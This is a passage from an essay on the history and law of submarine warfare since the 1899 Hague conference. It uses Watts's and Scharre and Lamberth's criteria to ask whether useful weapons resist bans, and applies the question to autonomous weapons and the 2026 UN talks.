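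Watts interprets this outcome as contempt for the Protocol, which seems too strong. The judges treated the rule as binding even though the major navies had ignored it, and they recorded the violations. But they would not punish a defeated admiral for something the winners had also done.

### Parks's diagnosis

In a 2000 essay, Parks asked why the submarine rules had failed. According to Watts's summary, he concluded that governments had adopted them as a substitute for arms control. Britain and its supporters could not get submarines abolished, so they wrote a humanitarian rule intended to make submarines useless. Parks considered this a disingenuous way to change the balance of naval power. He added that the rules may have been doomed anyway because submarines were so effective.

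Mallison had made much the same point in 1966 about the Washington rules, which he described as an attempt to do indirectly what the conference had declined to do directly. Some British writers of the interwar years also saw the mixed motives. In a 1936 article that Mallison quotes, Thuillier admitted that a ban on submarines would be "a great advantage to us" and warned against confusing pleas of humanity with self-interest.

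The diagnosis fits Britain better than the other signatories. The American advisory committee of 1921 wanted to keep submarines but still recommended that they follow the same rules as surface ships when they met merchant vessels. France and Japan, which signed the Protocol in 1936, had rejected abolition in 1930, so they can hardly have meant to abolish their own submarines indirectly. The duty to protect people on merchant ships was also older than the submarine, and the drowning of passengers in 1915–18 gave people a sincere reason to insist on it. But signing required little sacrifice in peacetime, and France and Japan may not have expected to obey the rule in a major war.

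Parks's argument about effectiveness is harder to answer. Stimson predicted in 1930 that states would use submarines in whatever way worked best, and in the next war they did. But the rule they broke took away most of the submarine's value in attacks on trade, so this doesn't show that states would break a rule that left the weapon useful.

### The law in 2026

Submarines are lawful warships, and states have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the 1930s. Under the American military's law-of-war manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships, though a rule may apply differently under water. Submarines barely appear in peacetime law. Klein, Purcell and McNally (2026) note in *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law* that only one of the more than 300 provisions in the UN Convention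 on the Law of the Sea explicitly mentions them. That provision requires them to surface when they cross another state's territorial sea.

The 1936 Protocol is still in force. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* gives the number of parties as 53. The UK Government lists the United States, Russia, Germany, Japan and Iran among them and records no withdrawals. This doesn't show that a navy would obey the Protocol. In the Lieber Institute's *Law of War Unmaking*, Watts argues that a treaty rule can lapse through long and deliberate non-compliance, although states seldom say so openly and the rule stays "on the books". The submarine rule may have lapsed in this way, given how it was violated in the Second World War. But the Nuremberg judges upheld it after the worst violations, and the best-known submarine attacks since then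 have been on warships, to which it does not apply.

Submarines sank an Indian frigate in 1971, the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in 1982 and a South Korean corvette in 2010. On 4 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, the submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate IRIS *Dena* off Sri Lanka. *Pete Hegseth called it ‘quiet death’* (Dwyer, 2026) put the dead at 87. The Pentagon said the US Navy had not sunk an enemy warship with a torpedo since the Second World War (Rahn, 2026, *US submarine torpedoes Iranian warship in Indian Ocean*).

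Iran's foreign minister called the US submarine's sinking of the frigate IRIS Dena "an atrocity at sea". According to Just Security, the legal debate was about the ship's location, its activities and the submarine's failure to attempt a rescue. Kraska (2026) argued in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* that the frigate was a lawful target. The University of Western Australia's *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* reached the same conclusion because the ship was reportedly outside Sri Lanka's territorial waters.

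It is less clear whether the *Charlotte* had to help the survivors. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires each side to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for the shipwrecked, as far as military circumstances permit. The *Dena* reportedly sank within two or three minutes, and Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 of its crew. The *Charlotte*'s duty depends on what it could have done without endangering itself. Dönitz's lawyers made a similar argument about merchant ships at Nuremberg.

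## Do useful weapons resist bans? The argument and its use for autonomous weapons

Submarines turned out to be extremely useful, and every attempt to abolish them for all states failed. It is tempting to explain the second fact by the first, and to expect the same of autonomous weapons. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. States keep weapons that they find effective.
2. Submarines were effective, which is why attempts to ban them failed.
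3. Autonomous weapons will be effective too.
4. A ban on autonomous weapons will therefore probably fail.

The law professor Sean Watts and the defence analyst Paul Scharre come close to arguing this. Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important factor, and finds few cases in which states gave up "a truly effective weapon" for humanitarian reasons, but he accepts that politics, culture, timing and personalities can outweigh any feature of the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also put military value first, but they think it too simple to conclude that no militarily valuable weapon can be banned.

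### Watts's criteria applied to 1899

Watts surveyed weapons from poison and the crossbow to the atomic bomb. He identified six features that help make a weapon regulation-tolerant or regulation-resistant, meaning that states are likely or unlikely to accept specific legal limits on it. His discussion of submarines starts in earnest with the Washington rules of 1922 and leaves out the Hague vote, so the last column below applies his criteria to a case he did not examine.

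| Feature | What Watts found | Submarines in 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States resist limits on weapons that reach previously safe targets or could win a war | Largely untested, but expected to reach blockading ships |
| Novelty | Mixed record | New to almost every navy |
| Deployment | States accept limits more readily before they have fielded a weapon | Only France had credible boats |
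| Medical compatibility | States resist limits on weapons whose wounds doctors can already treat | Hardly relevant to a weapon that sinks ships |
| Disruptiveness | Strong states try to suppress weapons that threaten their lead, and nearly always fail | A threat to British blockades |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes limits more likely | Little sign of any |

These features point to different outcomes, and Watts does not say how much each one matters. If deployment had been decisive, most delegations should have found the ban easy to accept, since they had no submarines to give up. About half of those voting did accept it, at least conditionally.

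Effectiveness is hard to apply to this case for a different reason. Only one submarine had sunk a warship by 1899, so the French and the Dutch must have been defending what they expected submarines to do for them, not a record of success. Those expectations depended on what kind of navy each country had.

The conference's vote on naval guns is good evidence for this. Captain Scheine proposed that for three or five years no state should adopt guns above 17 inches in calibre or armour thicker than 14 inches. According to Hull, Austria-Hungary, the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway voted for these limits on condition that everyone else accepted them. All four had wanted to keep submarines in the subcommission's discussion. Germany and Italy, which had offered to give up submarines on the same condition, voted against limiting guns. The Siamese delegate also opposed a ban on new explosives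 because he considered explosives a special means of defence for small powers. He made much the same argument about submarines.

The first premise should therefore be that states keep weapons they expect to help them more than they help their rivals. Unlike the original premise, this one explains the position of Britain, whose naval intelligence director, Custance, wanted to ban the submarine because he expected it to work.

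### What else the delegates agreed to ban

The conference considered several other weapons, and the results fit Watts's point about deployment fairly well.

| Proposal | Use of the weapon in 1899 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dropping explosives from balloons | Almost none | Unanimous, for five years |
| Ban on gas shells | None | 24 of 26 states signed |
| Ban on expanding bullets | Britain had them | Adopted over British opposition |
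| Limits on naval guns and armour | All major navies had heavy guns and armour | Left for governments to study |
| Ban on building new rams | Many existing warships had them | No rule |
| Ban on using submarines | Only France had credible boats | No rule |

The failure to ban submarines does not by itself show that they were especially valuable. The delegates also failed to ban the ram, an old weapon that long-range guns were making obsolete.

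Support for the balloon ban fell as the weapon improved. Captain Crozier, an American delegate, argued that perfected balloons might shorten wars, so he wanted a ban of only five years. Russia tried for ten and failed, and the delegates then accepted five unanimously. By the time of the second Hague conference in 1907, a German airship had reached 30 miles an hour, and the French prime minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in another airship. This time 29 states voted to renew the ban, seven abstained, and eight voted against, including France, Germany and Russia. Japan abstained because the great military powers were divided, and it saw little use in binding itself towards some of them while it had to keep up with the rest. Watts notes that the renewed ban did not significantly restrict bombing in later wars.

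Support thus fell as airships became more useful, as one would expect if useful weapons resist bans. This also suggests that Russia might have found it easier to win agreement to the submarine ban ten years earlier.

### Mahan and the gas shells

Mahan, who fought the ban on gas shells at every stage, gave three reasons, which Hull printed from Mahan's report to his government:

- No such shell was in practical use or had been properly tested. Delegates would be voting without knowing whether it would be decisive, or whether it would cause more injury than was needed to disable an enemy.
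- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and perfidious too, and everyone now used them. Gas might prove more merciful than existing weapons, or less.
- It was illogical to worry about suffocating men with gas while allowing a torpedo attack at midnight that threw four or five hundred men into the sea to drown.

Andrew White, who led the American delegation, wrote in his diary that there was a forceful answer to this. Gas could kill large numbers of women and children in a town, while navies used torpedoes only against military targets. "I am not satisfied with our attitude on this question," he added, but as a layman he felt he could not overrule the experts.

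Watts opens his 2015 article with a remark by Mahan, citing the official record of the 1899 conference, that people have always called new weapons barbarous and then adopted them anyway. The remark makes the same point as Mahan's second reason, so it almost certainly comes from the gas debate. If so, it is an odd opening for an article on why states resist limits, because Mahan lost that debate and states did eventually give up gas as a normal weapon of war.

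States did not give up poison gas quickly. Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. In April it released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres, arguing that the Hague declaration covered only projectiles. All sides were soon firing gas shells. In the Second World War the main powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned possession as well as use, and by 2022 states had destroyed 99 per cent of the stocks they had declared.

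Watts attributes this success partly to gas never having offered much military advantage. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree. They think gas stayed in storage in the Second World War because each side knew that using it would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. But they point out that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered.

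The argument risks becoming circular, because anyone who assumes that a banned weapon must have been ineffective can dismiss every counterexample to the first premise. Expanding bullets are a better test because people still use them outside war. Police forces prefer them because they are more likely to stop the person they hit and less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Armies have still mostly kept to the 1899 ban, but they can manage without expanding bullets because ordinary bullets do nearly the same job. In 1899 a weak navy had no comparable substitute for the submarine.

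The lack of unanimity also does not by itself explain why the submarine ban failed, since the gas declaration went ahead without the United States and Britain. But a submarine ban would have been of little use without France.

### Whether a ban would have held

Scharre and Lamberth separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can tell if others are complying, and how many states have to take part.

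Scharre and Lamberth take much of their point about clarity from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open where, when and how much. Rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others tend to break down in war. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that arms control for submarines might have worked if states had tried to ban them entirely instead of regulating their use.

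But states did try to ban submarines, in 1899, 1921 and 1930, and could not agree. The suggestion makes sense only as a claim about what would have happened if they had agreed. Even that claim is doubtful, because a country losing a war at sea would have had far more to gain from breaking a submarine ban than from using gas.

Their account of 1899 also needs correcting. They write that the delegates voted the ban down, but by Hull's count slightly more states voted for it than against. They also say the attempted bans of 1899 and 1921–22 were meant to reduce civilian casualties. That fits the British case at Washington, but nobody seems to have mentioned civilians when the delegates discussed submarines in 1899. They do quote a Belgian delegate who recalled in 1907 that "most of the Powers seemed ready" to accept the Russian proposal if everyone did, but who no longer saw any sign of such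 willingness.

Watts thinks a weapon can be resistant to a ban but tolerant of limits on its use. This is compatible with Scharre and Lamberth's seemingly opposite advice because the two views are about different stages. Limits on use are easier to adopt, but complete bans may be easier to keep. With submarines, governments refused the ban, accepted the 1936 rule on attacking merchant ships, and broke that rule in the next war.

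The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, she lists eight factors:

- whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- whether it is inherently indiscriminate
- whether it has proved militarily useful
- whether it is the only means of doing something
- whether the ban is narrow and clear
- whether earlier treaties already cover the weapon
- what campaigners and the public think
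- how many states, and which ones, support the ban

The last of these mattered most in 1899. Crootof argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if nearly every state ratifies it except those that make or use the weapon.

### Are autonomous weapons a similar case?

In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied his criteria to autonomous weapons and found signs of both tolerance and resistance. On balance, he thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a preemptive ban, or to any specific rule that enough of them would ratify. His main reason was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be.

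That differs from the argument's third premise, that they will be effective. It can be reconciled with his 2015 article's finding that states readily gave up weapons of doubtful value, because a weapon that has proved disappointing in use is different from one that might still turn out to be decisive. The Dutch and the Siamese refused to give up the submarine in 1899 for much the same reason. But the delegates knew even less about gas shells and balloons, and banned both. Uncertainty makes some governments cautious about giving up a weapon and others willing to do so while they would lose little.

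By late 2026, drones able to strike targets on their own had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If Watts is right about deployment, limits will become harder to agree on as more armed forces buy these weapons. Blinding lasers are an encouraging precedent, because states banned them in 1995 before anyone had fielded one. But that ban was narrow and still allowed armies to dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, so they gave up little by accepting it, much less than they would under a ban on all autonomous weapons.

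The largest difference from 1899 is which countries want the weapon. In 1899, the country with the strongest navy was willing to give up submarines, while several with weaker navies refused. Now the United States and Russia want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have proposed negotiating limits. This looks more like the campaign against landmines, which the United States, Russia and China also resisted. That could change if autonomous drones become a cheap way to hold off a larger army, since some small states may then come to value them as the Dutch valued submarines.

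Autonomous weapons also have a worse reputation than submarines had in 1899. An international campaign opposes them, and so do the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Pope Leo XIV. By Watts's notoriety criterion, this should help a ban. Campaigners against landmines won a treaty even though armies everywhere already used them.

A submarine ban would have been easier in other respects, because it is clear whether a boat can dive, while autonomy depends on how much a human controls and at what point. Scharre and Lamberth add that an autonomous missile or vehicle can look exactly like an ordinary one, because the difference is in the software. A state that admitted inspectors could install different software after they left. One remedy they consider is to restrict weapons by features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones however they are controlled. Such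 a rule would be easier to check, but it would meet more resistance because it would also take away weapons that armies use under human control.

The number of states involved also matters. In 1899 France was the essential participant because it had the submarines. Many more governments would have to comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, because much of the technology behind them is civilian and widely available.

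### The UN talks after November 2026

States have been discussing autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties have to work this way, whereas governments in the 1899 submarine debate chose to make their support depend on unanimity.

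In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Support was broader still in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

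The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the text changed during the week. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. At first, most states supported negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposal were in dispute. In the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

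States therefore have until 2028 to work out an instrument whose content and legal force are still undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Russia took a very different position in 1899, when it put the submarine ban on the conference programme.

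Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to make them elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in 1997, and states have since destroyed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines. But the treaty did not bind Russia, and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine some of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty.
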